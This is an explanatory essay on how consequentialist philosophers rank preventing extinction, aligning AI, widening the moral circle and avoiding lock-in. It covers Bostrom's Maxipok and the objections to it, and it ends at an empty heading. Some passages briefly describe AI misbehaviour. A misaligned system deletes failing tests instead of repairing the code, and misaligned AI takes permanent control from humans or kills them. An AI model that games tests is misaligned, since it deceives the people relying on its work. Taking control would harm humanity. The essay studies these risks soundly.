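# How consequentialists rank preventing extinction, aligning AI, widening the moral circle and avoiding lock-in

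## The four aims and how a consequentialist compares them

Consequentialism is the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. Many consequentialists also hold that a life in a thousand years counts as much as a life today. Far more people may live in the future than have lived so far, so anyone who accepts both claims has to think about the very long run. The literature on improving the long-run future often discusses four aims: preventing human extinction, aligning advanced artificial intelligence (AI), widening the circle of beings whose interests count, and keeping bad values and institutions from becoming permanent. Because money and researchers are scarce, several writers have published rankings of these aims, and the rankings conflict.

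Preventing human extinction is the easiest aim to picture. For example, a laboratory that screens sewage for engineered viruses might give enough warning to stop a pandemic that would otherwise kill everyone.

AI alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers intend. If a company asks an AI system to repair a program that fails its tests, for example, a misaligned system might delete the tests instead. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines alignment more broadly, as a system's propensity to use its capabilities "in line with human intentions, values, or norms", where the humans may be developers, users, a particular community or society as a whole. The narrower definition separates the question of whether a system does what its designers intend from the question of whether their intentions are good.

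Moral circle expansion is the effort to extend moral concern to sentient beings that now get little of it. Examples include campaigns to ban battery cages for hens and campaigns to legally protect digital minds, which are minds that run on computers and might have experiences that matter morally.

Lock-in happens when civilisation enters a state of values, institutions or power that it is extremely unlikely ever to leave. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) suggest the modest precaution of putting reauthorisation clauses into major treaties, particularly those on digital rights and space resources, so that later generations have to choose the rules again.

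### Where the aims overlap and where they part

An AI system that does exactly what its designers intend can still do harm if their intentions are bad. The owner of a factory farm, for example, could use one to pack in more animals. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) imagines a totalitarian regime that takes over the world. A resistance movement forms and people keep hoping, but only the regime's inner core knows that powerful AI has made its rule permanent. That AI may be perfectly aligned with the dictators.

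Misalignment would not necessarily kill everyone. In an AI takeover, misaligned systems permanently take control from humans. MacAskill and Assadi describe a version in which a superintelligent AI creates a nearly worthless future but conserves *Homo sapiens*, much as people have conserved giant pandas. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* argues that human survival through an AI's industrial expansion would depend on whether the AI's motivation to keep people alive outweighs the burden of doing so. Alignment work therefore prevents extinction in some scenarios, and in others it prevents a takeover that would leave billions of people alive but powerless.

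Survival also does little to determine whose interests count. A civilisation could avoid every war and pandemic, spread to other planets, and still adopt a permanent constitution that makes digital minds property. MacAskill and Assadi think that decisions about the legal rights of digital beings could become permanent after artificial general intelligence (AI that equals or surpasses humans at almost all cognitive tasks) arrives.

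A single project can serve several aims. 80,000 Hours' *Mitigating Extinction Risk Isn't The Only Reason to Work on AI* recommends research on AI consciousness, so that the interests of any morally important AIs count while people are making momentous decisions. Such research aims both to widen the moral circle and to avoid lock-in. Sentience Institute divides the field differently, into population risks, which concern how many individuals the future contains, and quality risks, which concern how well their lives go. Extinction is the extreme population risk. Sentience Institute classes moral circle expansion and some AI safety work as work on quality risks, but notes that the two kinds of work may overlap substantially.

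### Expected value and the total view

Nobody knows which of these futures will come about, so a consequentialist needs a way to compare options with uncertain outcomes. The usual method is to compare their expected value, which is found by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. A project with a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives, and otherwise no effect, has an expected value of 100 lives saved, so it ranks above a project that is certain to save 50. Some philosophers reject this method, especially when the probabilities are tiny and the stakes are enormous. Greaves uses expected value for concreteness and points out that anyone with another decision theory can substitute their own measure.

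The method averages the values of possible outcomes, and those values most often come from the total view, on which an outcome is better the greater its sum of wellbeing. Adding a happy life then makes the world better, just as improving an existing life does. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) uses a simple version, in which lives usually have positive value, two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and a life's value doesn't depend on when it takes place or whether the person exists yet. He calls this the simplest case and says the assumptions could be relaxed.

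On this view, extinction is far worse than the deaths it involves, because it also prevents all future human lives. Bostrom quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit held that the difference between the two wars is very much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second war would end human history. He thought most people believe the opposite. Bostrom calculates that if Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can sustain a billion people, there is room for at least 10<sup>16</sup> more lives of normal length, over a million times the number of people alive now.

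This reasoning leads easily to longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter greatly. MacAskill and Assadi define its strong form as the view that the most important feature of today's most important decisions is their effect on the long-term future. They add that a strong longtermist need not accept the total view, utilitarianism or risk neutrality.

Extinction is a much smaller loss for someone who gives no weight to adding happy lives. On a person-affecting view, roughly, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody, which excludes people who never come to exist. A crude version of the calculation therefore counts the roughly eight billion people whom extinction would kill but not the 10<sup>16</sup> missing lives, which shrinks the loss by a factor of more than a million. Greaves is more careful and says only that it is less clear what a person-affecting approach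 implies about extinction. Bostrom adds that beings with mature technology might have potentially unlimited life spans, in which case even a person-affecting theorist has reason to care how the very long run goes.

The other aims lose less when happy lives stop counting as additions. Greaves expects that people who doubt the badness of extinction would still regard some other outcomes, such as a totalitarian takeover made possible by technology, as existential catastrophes. There is an obvious reason: that future contains people living badly, and their misery counts on almost any view. (Whether the future would be good on balance is a separate dispute, and it matters a great deal to those who put suffering first.)

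### Extinction and existential catastrophe

Much confusion in this area comes from treating extinction risk and existential risk as the same thing. Bostrom counts a risk as existential if it threatens to wipe out intelligent life from Earth prematurely, or to drastically and permanently ruin that life's chances of developing in a desirable way. He uses "humanity" to mean all Earth-originating intelligent life, including AI, so the replacement of *Homo sapiens* by a worthy successor would not automatically count as an existential catastrophe.

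He distinguishes four classes, built around "technological maturity", a level of productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum:

- **Human extinction**: humanity dies out before it reaches maturity.
- **Permanent stagnation**: humanity survives but never gets there, for instance because civilisation collapses and never recovers.
- **Flawed realisation**: humanity gets there in a way that is dismally and irremediably flawed. One of his examples is a rich civilisation of machines that lack consciousness, with nobody there to enjoy the wealth.
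- **Subsequent ruination**: humanity gets there with good prospects and later ruins them for good.

One can recognise extinction and stagnation without a theory of value, but identifying flawed realisation or subsequent ruination requires judging what a good future would be. People with different values will therefore disagree about which futures fit those two categories. Bostrom also denies that an existential catastrophe is bad by definition, because one catastrophe could prevent a worse one.

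Greaves explains why existential catastrophe can't be defined as extinction alone. Humanity must die out eventually, if only because of the heat death of the universe, so at most *premature* extinction could be the catastrophe. The species as such doesn't matter either. She even allows that if an AI that feels nothing took over and every human died, this need not be an existential catastrophe, provided the AI then created large numbers of beings whose lives went very well. The definition would also miss outcomes that seem about as bad as extinction, such as a nuclear war after which advanced civilisation never re-emerges, a permanent world dictatorship, or climate change so extreme that Earth can support far fewer people from then on.

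Her own preferred definition makes an existential catastrophe an event that permanently destroys a large fraction of humanity's expected value. Immediate, painless extinction sets the scale. Write *V* for the value of the future, *C* for the event and *X* for painless extinction. Leaving permanence aside, *C* qualifies if

$$E[V] - E[V_C] > \alpha\,(E[V] - E[V_X])$$

where the subscript means "supposing that this event happened" and α is a large fraction. Greaves says that 90% would do for α, and that 50% would be reasonable too.

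Expected value captures losses that Bostrom's term "potential" can miss. Greaves gives the example of a dictatorship that will very probably last until humanity dies out, with about a 1% chance that somebody overthrows it. If we assign invented values of 100 to the future without the regime, 5 to life under it and 0 to extinction, the expected value after the takeover is 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 100, or 5.95. The takeover has therefore destroyed about 94% of the future's expected value. But if "potential" means the value of the best future still possible, it remains at 100, so a definition based on it is too weak because it misses this dictatorship.

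The subscript also needs care, because Greaves's definition covers only what an event would cause, not what it indicates. Suppose people in the story of the secretly permanent regime one day discover the truth. Their expectations collapse, but the discovery has caused none of the loss. Greaves wants the takeover to count as the catastrophe and the discovery to count as evidence of it.

"Reducing existential risk" therefore covers much more than preventing extinction. It includes alignment work that averts a worthless future under AI control, and work on the moral circle and lock-in when the potential loss is large enough. For example, preventing a permanent constitution that would destroy 95% of the future's value counts as reducing existential risk. If the constitution would destroy only 5%, preventing it is instead a trajectory change, which is a lasting change in how good the future is,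 given that no existential catastrophe occurs. *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions* criticizes this vocabulary for building in assumptions that began as heuristics and now steer people away from expected value analysis.

### The next dollar

A ranking of aims, in the sense that matters to a donor or a researcher, concerns the next unit of money or work. It can differ from a ranking by importance. A common method compares problems by scale (how much is at stake), neglectedness (how little is being done) and tractability (how far added effort helps). One can write the three as a product:

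$$\frac{\text{good done}}{\text{extra dollar}} = \frac{\text{good done}}{\text{share of problem solved}} \times \frac{\text{share solved}}{\text{\% more resources}} \times \frac{\text{\% more resources}}{\text{extra dollar}}$$

The factors on the right-hand side are, from left to right, scale, tractability and neglectedness. A million dollars adds 1% to a field that spends 100 million a year, but 0.01% to one that spends 10 billion. The intermediate units cancel, so anyone who can directly estimate how much of a problem an extra dollar would solve doesn't need a separate neglectedness score.

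Forethought's *Better Futures* compares improving our chance of survival with improving the quality of the future, by scale alone. Suppose the chance of survival, meaning that we avoid a near-total loss of value this century, is above 80%, but the future we should expect if we survive is less than 10% as good as the best feasible one. Then there is more room to improve quality than survival. If the figures are exactly 80% and 10%, and the best feasible future is worth 100, the expected value is 8. Guaranteeing survival would raise it to 10, while achieving the best feasible quality would raise it to 80.

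Where a donor should give also depends on what extra money would achieve. Suppose the next ten million dollars could either raise the chance of survival by 0.1 percentage points or raise quality from 10 to 10.01. (These figures are made up; nobody has measured the real ones.) Survival work would then gain 0.001 × 10 = 0.01, and quality work would gain 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008. Survival comes first, although quality has 36 times as much room for improvement. If other donors then fund the cheapest survival projects, so that ten million dollars buys only half as much safety as before, the gain from survival work falls to 0.005 and the order reverses. Two people can therefore agree about everything at stake and still rank the aims differently, because they disagree about what effort achieves or are writing in different years.

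### The chance of a good outcome, or its expected value

"Maximise the probability of good outcomes" can be read in two ways. The first is to draw a line between acceptable and unacceptable outcomes and maximise the chance of ending up above it. The second is to maximise expected value, so it also matters how far above or below the line the outcome falls.

Suppose any outcome worth more than zero is acceptable. Option A is certain to lead to an outcome worth 50. Option B has a 90% chance of an outcome worth 100 and a 10% chance of one worth nothing. Option A is more likely to lead to an acceptable outcome (100% to 90%), but Option B has the higher expected value (90 to 50).

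The threshold reading depends on where the threshold is set. If it rises to 60, A never meets it and B still does nine times in ten, so the ranking reverses even though the outcomes are the same. The threshold reading also ignores how bad a failure would be. If B's worthless outcome is replaced with one worth −1,000, such as a future of vast suffering, B still has a 90% chance of an acceptable result. But its expected value falls to −10, so A ranks higher on both readings if the original threshold is kept.

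Maxipok, Bostrom's rule of thumb, is to maximise the probability of an outcome without existential catastrophe, so it falls on the threshold side. Bostrom recommends it as an aid to prioritisation and says it does not hold absolutely. It approximates expected value well if the futures above the threshold are all worth about the same. If A's sure outcome had been worth 95 instead of 50, A would have ranked first on both readings.

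## Existential risk first: Bostrom's rule

The best-known ranking puts reducing existential risk above every other aim. It grew out of a calculation in *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom 2003) about delays in settling space. Bostrom observes that an advanced civilisation could support people with the energy that stars now give off unused, so a consequentialist who counts future lives has to treat each year of delay as a loss.

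### What a second of delay costs

Bostrom calculates the loss for the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. He assumes it contains about 10<sup>13</sup> stars. A planet-sized computer powered by one star could perform perhaps 10<sup>42</sup> operations per second, and a human brain performs about 10<sup>17</sup> or fewer. Each star could therefore support about 10<sup>25</sup> simulated minds, and the whole supercluster could support 10<sup>38</sup>. If each simulated life lasts a century, a century's delay means 10<sup>38</sup> fewer lives. A century has about 3 × 10<sup>9</sup> seconds, so each second of delay means roughly 3 × 10<sup>28</sup> fewer lives, which Bostrom rounds up to 10<sup>29</sup>.

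Many people doubt that a computer could have experiences, so Bostrom repeats the calculation with biological humans, ten billion to a star, and still gets more than ten trillion lives per second. He says that the exact numbers don't matter, only that they are huge. He declines to rely on a larger published estimate, 10<sup>46</sup> lives per century, because it assumes that a civilisation could use all the wasted resources, and no known technology comes close to that.

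So far, this argument seems to favor settling space sooner. An invention that brought settlement forward by one second would be worth at least ten trillion lives, and few charities could do as much good.

### Why safety still beats speed

Bostrom concludes that reducing existential risk matters more than settling space sooner. Galaxies last for billions of years, so the years or decades by which people could now shift the date of settlement are a tiny fraction of the future that an existential catastrophe would almost entirely destroy. He estimates that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

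A simple model reproduces the figure. Suppose the resources of space last *T* years, a settled civilisation produces value at a steady rate, and *P* is the chance that settlement ever happens. After a delay of *d* years, the expected value of the future, as a share of the maximum, is

$$P\left(1-\frac{d}{T}\right)$$

An extra percentage point of *P* offsets the delay when (*P* + 0.01)(1 − *d*/*T*) = *P*, which gives *d* = 0.01*T*/(*P* + 0.01). If *T* is a billion years and *P* is 99%, *d* is 10 million years. If *P* is 80%, *d* is about 12 million years, because a delay does less expected harm when there is a smaller chance of having a future to delay. On the same assumptions, a ten-year delay is about as bad as an extra millionth of a percentage point of risk.

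Bostrom therefore advises standard utilitarians to make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four". People who value friendship, knowledge or noble character, and not only pleasure, will reach the same conclusion if they accept that a good life counts no less because many other people exist or because it is far off. Bostrom thinks these two conditions can be relaxed slightly.

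The argument changes on a person-affecting view, where Bostrom estimates the loss from sudden extinction at about 40 years of life for each of the six billion people alive when he wrote. That is a huge disaster, but it is comparable to world poverty or disease, and no longer a reason to neglect everything else. He adds that if some people alive today have even a 1% chance of living long enough to enjoy the settlement of space, their possible gains may be astronomical too. Because they have to survive until then, faster technological progress matters again, and the person-affecting utilitarian must weigh the risk that people die of old age against the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone. The total utilitarian should always choose safety over speed when the two conflict.

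(The phrase "astronomical waste" has since drifted. As the reference entry *astronomical waste* points out, writers who cite it in favour of longtermism usually mean the cost of never expanding, or of expanding badly, where Bostrom's title referred to the cost of expanding late.)

### From the calculation to Maxipok

The 2013 paper makes the same case without leaving Earth. It takes the 10<sup>16</sup> future lives that this planet alone could hold and asks what a minute reduction in risk would be worth. One millionth of one percentage point is 10<sup>−8</sup>, so

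$$10^{16}\times 10^{-8}=10^{8}$$

By this reckoning, a reduction in risk far too small to measure is worth a hundred million lives. Bostrom bases Maxipok on this reasoning.

Following maxipok doesn't require working on extinction in particular, because someone survives in three of Bostrom's four classes of existential catastrophe. Aligning AI, widening the moral circle and avoiding lock-in also address catastrophes in these classes, though which class each addresses depends on the scenario.

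A misaligned AI that killed everyone and then broke down would cause extinction. If it instead went on to build an enormous civilisation containing nothing of value, that would be a flawed realisation, because Bostrom counts AI as part of Earth-originating intelligent life, which would have reached technological maturity. Lock-in can fall under three of Bostrom's categories. A world government that permanently banned research would cause permanent stagnation, while one that allowed research but enslaved digital minds would cause a flawed realisation. A mature and happy civilisation that handed power to an unremovable tyrant would suffer subsequent ruination.

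A moral circle that stays too narrow counts as an existential catastrophe only in severe cases, mostly as a flawed realisation. A mature civilisation that runs on trillions of miserable digital workers whom nobody thinks worth protecting is dismal enough to meet the definition. If nearly everyone lives well but people go on keeping a few million animals in bad conditions, the future is worse than it might have been, but it isn't an existential catastrophe.

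Maxipok therefore does not rank the four aims. A dollar should go wherever it most reduces the total probability of catastrophe, which could be a campaign about digital minds. The rule's one firm instruction is to ignore improvements that would not avert a catastrophe, and most of the criticism has focused on that instruction.

### Beckstead's objection and Bostrom's reply

In *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, Beckstead (2013) accepts that the long-run future matters most but denies it follows that reducing existential risk is the priority. He distinguishes three ways an action can do good. It can bring ordinary, fairly short-run benefits, as when a doctor cures a child's blindness. It can speed up development. Or it can change the world's trajectory, meaning the broad course of its wealth, technology, culture and happiness over time.

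Edison, for example, mainly made the light bulb arrive sooner, since someone else would have invented it later. By contrast, the particular group of men who wrote the United States Constitution could easily have written a different document, and its place in law now makes it hard to change. Beckstead guesses that some present-day norms, values and political systems could persist in a similar way for far longer. Future people can usually fix the problems they inherit, but they won't fix something they don't consider a problem by their own values.

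Preventing an existential catastrophe is one extreme kind of trajectory change. Bostrom had shown that it matters more than speeding up development or providing ordinary benefits, but he had not compared it with other trajectory changes. Beckstead concedes that extinction matters far more than a reform that makes the future one millionth better. But the size of a problem is weak evidence about where to work, because neglectedness and tractability also count. He proposes keeping the first half of Bostrom's argument and changing the conclusion to say that what matters most is how our actions change the trajectory. In a later restatement, Beckstead adds that astronomical waste may consist in a lower quality of life as well as a smaller population.

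He also thinks the change favours broad work such as better education, better science and the spread of humanitarian values. One can list the main threats to survival and plan against each. Nobody could have listed in advance the lasting effects of the life of Jesus. (Broad work has the matching weakness that nobody can say how large its effects will be, which Beckstead admits.)

Bostrom replied by e-mail, and Beckstead published the reply below his essay. Bostrom argues that weakening any principle makes it more likely to be true, but eventually reduces it to "do what is best", which gives no guidance. He adds that many trajectory changes already count as existential risks, because the term includes getting permanently stuck in a radically worse state. He considers the concept of existential risk useful to the extent that likely futures are either very good or very bad. He sees reason to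 expect this split because extinction is close to all-or-nothing and many sufficiently good civilisations might approach the best possible course over time.

In his reply, Bostrom concedes that the concept becomes less useful if there is instead a wide range of about equally likely futures, varying gradually from bad to good. We would then need a more complicated calculation. He allows that global values and coordination might affect the long-run outcome by degrees. He also points out that Maxipok leaves open whether to reduce risk directly or indirectly, so part of Beckstead's case for broad work is compatible with it. Beckstead responds that the astronomical waste argument can't settle the matter alone unless we are highly confident that surviving civilisations converge on something close to the best outcome.

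### Dichotomy

In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi call the disputed premise Dichotomy. Dichotomy is the claim that the value of possible futures clusters around two points, one low or near zero and the other very high, with little probability in between. It also includes the claim that no action available to us can move an outcome out of the two clusters.

The argument depends heavily on the second half. If futures clustered but a treaty could produce one halfway between the clusters, the treaty might be worth more than any reduction in risk. If both halves hold, and the differences within each cluster are small compared with the gap between them, almost all the good anyone can do comes from shifting probability from the low cluster to the high one. MacAskill and Assadi therefore state Maxipok as the claim that, in the decisions with the highest long-run stakes, an action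 that is near-best overall is also close to near-best when judged only by its effect on the chance of existential catastrophe.

A dictator who ruled the world forever seems to be a counterexample to Dichotomy, since he could presumably make the future superb, dreadful or anything in between. MacAskill and Assadi still think the claim is worth considering, and they examine three defences of it.

### Would surviving societies converge?

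The first defence of Bostrom's rule is his suggestion that good civilisations approach the best course. MacAskill and Assadi compare this to a planet's gravity, which captures objects that come close enough while others escape. If any society good enough to reach 1% of the best possible value will eventually reach 90%, then no society will settle permanently between those levels.

The immortal dictator is a problem here too. He might learn what is good and not care, or deliberately avoid moral knowledge if he suspects it would change his aims. Cultural evolution would not necessarily push every society to the same place either, since people who understand such pressures can coordinate to resist them.

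There is an ingenious economic argument on the other side. Suppose a person's satisfaction is the sum of a part that depends on spending on themselves, *x*, and a part that depends on spending on moral causes, *y*. Comfort has diminishing returns and moral causes do not, or have them far more slowly. For example, let

$$U=\ln x+0.000001\,y$$

Suppose someone values each dollar given to moral causes at 0.000001 and an extra dollar of comfort at 1/*x*, where *x* is the number of dollars they have already spent on themselves. Once they have spent a million dollars on themselves, they would give every further dollar to moral causes. Someone with a trillion dollars would give away all but a millionth of it. So in a future of immense wealth, even people who care only slightly about morality would give most of their resources to moral causes.

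MacAskill and Assadi reply that some selfish wants persist however much people have. One person may want to live as long as physics allows, and another to collect as many star systems as possible. Wanting to be the richest person alive is a modest wish if only one person has it, but a million people who share it will compete without limit. Spending on moral goals may also do no good, since believers might fill galaxies with temples to a god who doesn't exist.

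Some readers have offered a subtler argument for convergence. If people want to do whatever is right, and share their evidence and arguments, their opinions about what is right should become more alike. The argument fails for people whose concern is already fixed on something specific. If I want to help chickens and you want to help cows, sharing evidence won't give us the same goal, however much of it we share.

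Moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks, probably wouldn't be enough to make our successors converge on those truths either. On one version, moral truths have no causal power, so they can't lead anyone to believe them. Other versions make moral knowledge depend on a capacity for empathy, or on a certain way of reasoning, that our successors may lack. Even if every reasoning being would eventually accept the moral truths, a society might make irrevocable decisions long before then. Nobody has shown that convergence would be both likely and fast enough to prevent this.

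### If value has a ceiling

The second defence is that a near-best future is easy to reach if goodness has an upper limit. MacAskill and Assadi give the example of a total view that adds up everybody's wellbeing and then applies a function that flattens out, such as the hyperbolic tangent. If a future's total wellbeing is 3 on some scale, its value is tanh(3), or about 0.995. A thousand times as much wellbeing would raise the value only to about 1. On such a view, almost any civilisation that survives and thrives is close to the best possible.

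Many people find this intuitive. Imagine a hundred billion people on a restored Earth, all free and wonderfully happy, with hardly any suffering among humans, animals or machines. Few would swap the certainty of that world for a 0.1% chance of an even better one and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction.

However, the ceiling has to fall within a narrow range. It must be low enough for most surviving civilisations to come close to it, and high enough that we aren't close already, or longtermists would have no great upside to protect. A ceiling on the value of the whole universe also makes today's decisions depend on how well ancient societies and distant aliens have fared. If aliens are numerous, humanity can change the total only slightly, and within that small range value rises almost linearly with wellbeing. Twice as much wellbeing would then be about twice as good, and surviving civilisations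 would no longer cluster near the top.

The greatest difficulty concerns bad futures. Ten times as much bliss may not be ten times as good, but ten times as many beings in agony does seem about ten times as bad. MacAskill and Assadi test this with a solar system full of suffering beings and a machine that will either end it all painlessly or multiply the sufferers by ten. If badness grows in proportion, one should use the machine only if the painless ending has a probability above 90%. (The paper gives the condition as a probability below 0.1, which fits the chance of the larger hell.)

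If badness has no floor while goodness has a low ceiling, a choice among bad futures is no longer a choice between two clusters. Maxipok also faces a worse problem. Humanity could reach about 10<sup>22</sup> star systems. If one well-run solar system is already near the ceiling, a cosmos devoted to suffering would be more than 10<sup>22</sup> times as far below zero as the best future is above it. Human survival would then be bad in expectation if the probability of such a cosmos were greater than one in 10<sup>22</sup>. Hardly anybody is entitled to be confident that the probability is lower than that, even if it seems very unlikely, so a view adopted to support Maxipok ends up recommending extinction.

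### If the best is far better than the rest

The third defence, which doesn't depend on convergence or a ceiling, is that some way of using matter and energy may produce vastly more value than the others people are likely to choose. MacAskill and Assadi call the most valuable product, whatever it is, "valorium". On this view, a civilisation that makes valorium has an enormously better future than any that doesn't. The underlying claim, which they call "extremity of the best", is that the likely uses of resources, leaving out the near-best and harmful ones, are worth on average less than a thousandth as much as the most efficient ones.

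A more extreme version holds that moral value follows a power law, a distribution in which a few items account for nearly all of the total. The 86 billion neurons in one human brain would be enough for about 430 rats or nearly 300 million nematode worms. People disagree about which of these populations matters most, but it would be surprising if they all mattered equally. It would be just as surprising if human brains, which evolved to spread genes, were the best possible arrangement of matter for producing happiness. By one estimate, computers at the physical limit could use matter about 10<sup>20</sup> times as efficiently as brains do. If our descendants fill space with things like themselves because they are fond of them, they might capture as little as 10<sup>−20</sup> of the available value.

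This argument applies most strongly to classical utilitarians, but someone who values diversity could also lose almost everything they care about if a civilisation filled the galaxy with copies of one excellent thing. Someone whose values formed on Earth can reject the argument if they have no preference between one exotic computation and another, even after hearing all the arguments. They may then consider no exotic state 10<sup>20</sup> times better than another.

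MacAskill and Assadi argue that the best use of matter should be compared with the uses people are likely to choose, not with all possible arrangements. Nearly all possible arrangements are worthless, but nearly all also fail to be cars, and General Motors makes cars. The evidence on how the best use compares with likely ones is thin and mixed. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of love's ecstasy, and Dostoevsky said something similar about the seconds before an epileptic seizure. In one survey, more than half the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. On the other hand, perceived brightness, loudness and weight grow roughly with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and some evidence suggests that pleasure does too. Both patterns could hold if returns diminish within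 love and within ice cream, while love as a whole remains far better than ice cream.

They also ask readers to choose between two ten-year periods. In the first, every moment is as good as the best moments of your life. The second starts with three days of the best experience physically possible, followed by nearly ten years that are neither good nor bad on balance. Three days is a little under a thousandth of ten years, so anyone who prefers the first is treating the best possible experience as less than about a thousand times better than the best they have known. But people may lack the imagination to judge. MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic.

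Even if the defence succeeds, it has an awkward consequence. Bostrom's definition counts a dismal and permanent shortfall in value as an existential catastrophe, so if only valorium matters, nearly every pleasant, democratic, spacefaring future is a catastrophe. Maxipok would still be correct, but following it would mean something completely different in practice. The main danger would be that survivors want the wrong things, so moral reflection and widening the moral circle would take priority over protection against asteroids and pandemics.

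### Divided resources and uncertainty

MacAskill and Assadi have two further objections that apply whichever defence one prefers. The simpler is that different groups may divide the future among themselves. If valorium-makers hold 30% of the star systems and everyone else does nothing of value, the future is worth 30% of the maximum, and its value rises in proportion to their share. Nothing in this scenario pushes that share towards 0% or 100%.

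Raising the share can then matter more than raising the chance of survival. If, for illustration, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 80% and the expected share is 30%, raising the chance by one percentage point adds 0.3 on a scale of 100, while raising the share by one percentage point adds 0.8.

Trade could improve on a crude split. Environmentalists might want the few star systems with habitable planets, while patient utilitarians take the distant stars that nobody else wants, so each side would get most of what it values. But trade needs property rights and peace, and those arrangements can be better or worse by degrees.

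Division among a very large number of groups might restore Dichotomy. With millions of independent territories, good and bad choices would average out, all surviving futures would be worth about the same, and the main task would be to survive until the division. This is a fair objection to MacAskill and Assadi's picture of a few large blocs, but it assumes that the territories make independent mistakes. If they all inherit the same indifference to digital minds from the society that divided, the average value falls, and a change made before the division would spread to all of them.

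Their other objection is that nobody knows enough to rely on Dichotomy. Suppose you give half your credence to a theory on which futures form two clusters and half to one on which they spread evenly. Your overall distribution then has plenty of probability in the middle. MacAskill and Assadi admit that this argument overlooks how much is at stake on each theory. If the best futures would be a hundred times better on the first theory than on the second, the first will dominate the calculation even at equal credence.

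They therefore ask whether Dichotomy would raise the stakes in this way. Answering that requires comparing amounts of value across moral theories, and philosophers have no agreed method for doing so. None of the five methods they try makes the best outcomes better if value has a ceiling than if it doesn't. Two of the methods do make the best outcomes better under extremity of the best, but those two also give even more weight to wilder theories. If the best use of resources might be a thousand times better than the rest, it might also be a hundred thousand times better, and it is hard to be a hundred times more confident in the first figure than in the second. Repeating this step makes the expected value grow without limit. If an argument for Dichotomy rests on those methods, the decision will therefore depend on whichever theory assigns the most value to the best outcomes.

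A quite different defence of a rule like Bostrom's is that perhaps no change short of the end of civilisation lasts. MacAskill and Assadi point out that this would justify a narrower rule, to maximise the chance that civilisation of human origin survives in some form. An AI that killed every human and continued civilisation would satisfy that rule, so alignment would no longer rank near the top of the list.

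### A weaker Dichotomy

Some defenders of Maxipok think these objections attack a claim Bostrom never made. He offered a rule of thumb, which is neither true nor false and should be judged by how often it gives good advice and whether another usable rule would do better. On this view, little follows from a single case where Maxipok goes wrong, such as MacAskill and Assadi's world government, which removes a small risk of extinction but makes the whole future slightly worse.

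They also say that a weaker form of Dichotomy is enough. It concerns only things that civilisation might lock in with predictable long-run effects. On this version, most such things would either do little harm or leave the future less than 10% as good as it would otherwise have been. The seriously harmful ones would be existential catastrophes in their own right, so someone following Maxipok would already be trying to prevent them. This version allows rare exceptions, such as an even division of space.

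This weaker version is much easier to believe than the strict one, and most of the counterexamples don't refute it. But it is a claim about frequencies, and nobody has data on them. A constitution that denies rights to digital minds might ruin the future if digital minds make up most of the population and live badly, or it might do little harm if their owners treat them well anyway. People who accept all of Bostrom's framework could disagree about which would happen, and therefore about whether campaigning for those rights falls under Maxipok.

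The rule is also practical because rival governments can agree not to end the world even if they disagree about its future. Agreement on which values or institutions should last is much harder to reach, so a movement that seeks it may be drawn into a struggle for power that it could have avoided by working on survival.

### Thorstad's objection: a long future needs low risk

All of this assumes that averting a catastrophe now secures an enormous future. In *High risk, low reward*, David Thorstad disputes that assumption while granting expected value reasoning and the total view.

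His basic model, which he takes from the philosopher Toby Ord, has three assumptions. Every century of human existence has the same value, *v*. Every century carries the same risk of catastrophe, *r*. And every catastrophe is extinction, after which nothing of value happens. The chance of getting through *i* centuries is (1 − *r*)<sup>*i*</sup>, so the expected value of the future is

$$V=v\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}(1-r)^i=\frac{v(1-r)}{r}$$

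Suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, and leaves later centuries as they were. The chance of surviving this century rises by *fr*. Survival brings this century's value plus the whole future beyond it, *v* + *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, which simplifies to *v*/*r*. The gain is therefore

$$fr\times\frac{v}{r}=fv$$

The risk *r* cancels out. If *r* = 0.2 and *f* = 0.5, the future is initially worth 0.8*v*/0.2, or 4*v*. Halving this century's risk raises the chance of surviving it from 80% to 90%, which makes the future worth 0.9 × 5*v*, or 4.5*v*. The gain is half a century's worth of value. If the risk is 2%, halving it for this century raises the future's value from 49*v* to 49.5*v*, which is the same gain. Even eliminating this century's risk would add only *v*.

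Halving a risk of 20% may be a greater achievement than halving one of 2%, which suggests comparing cuts of equal percentage points instead. On that comparison, the case for reducing risk is even weaker for anyone who thinks the danger is high. Cutting the risk by a fixed amount *f*, from *r* to *r* − *f*, is worth *fv*/*r*, so a percentage point is worth a hundred times less when the risk is 20% than when it is 0.2%.

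Bostrom's 10<sup>16</sup> future lives amount to a billion in each of ten million centuries. At a constant existential risk of 20% per century, we should expect only four more centuries. Reducing the risk by one millionth of one percentage point is then worth 10<sup>−8</sup> × 10<sup>9</sup>/0.2, or 50 lives, rather than Bostrom's 10<sup>8</sup>.

Thorstad tests several assumptions that would raise the value of cutting risk. If the *n*th century is worth *n* times the first, whose value is *v*, cutting this century's risk is worth *fv*/*r*. If value grows with the square of time, it is worth *fv*(2 − *r*)/*r*<sup>2</sup>. With a 20% risk per century (*r* = 0.2) that is halved this century (*f* = 0.5), the gains are 2.5*v* and 22.5*v*. These are improvements, but they are not astronomical. If every century were equally valuable, halving the risk in all future centuries at once would be worth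 5*v*.

Settling Bostrom's supercluster would involve much more growth than that. But light takes around a million centuries to cross it, and at a risk of 20% per century, the chance of surviving even a hundred centuries is about one in five billion. A very rapid early expansion could still make the total large, but the figures in *Astronomical Waste* depend on risk staying low for a very long time.

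Thorstad expects his models to lower the value of work on the rival long-term aims as well. If civilisation will probably end within a few centuries, better values and constitutions can do good only until then. His objection therefore raises the relative priority of work for people alive today, though he allows that some protection against catastrophe may be cheap enough to justify for their sake alone.

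### If the danger passes

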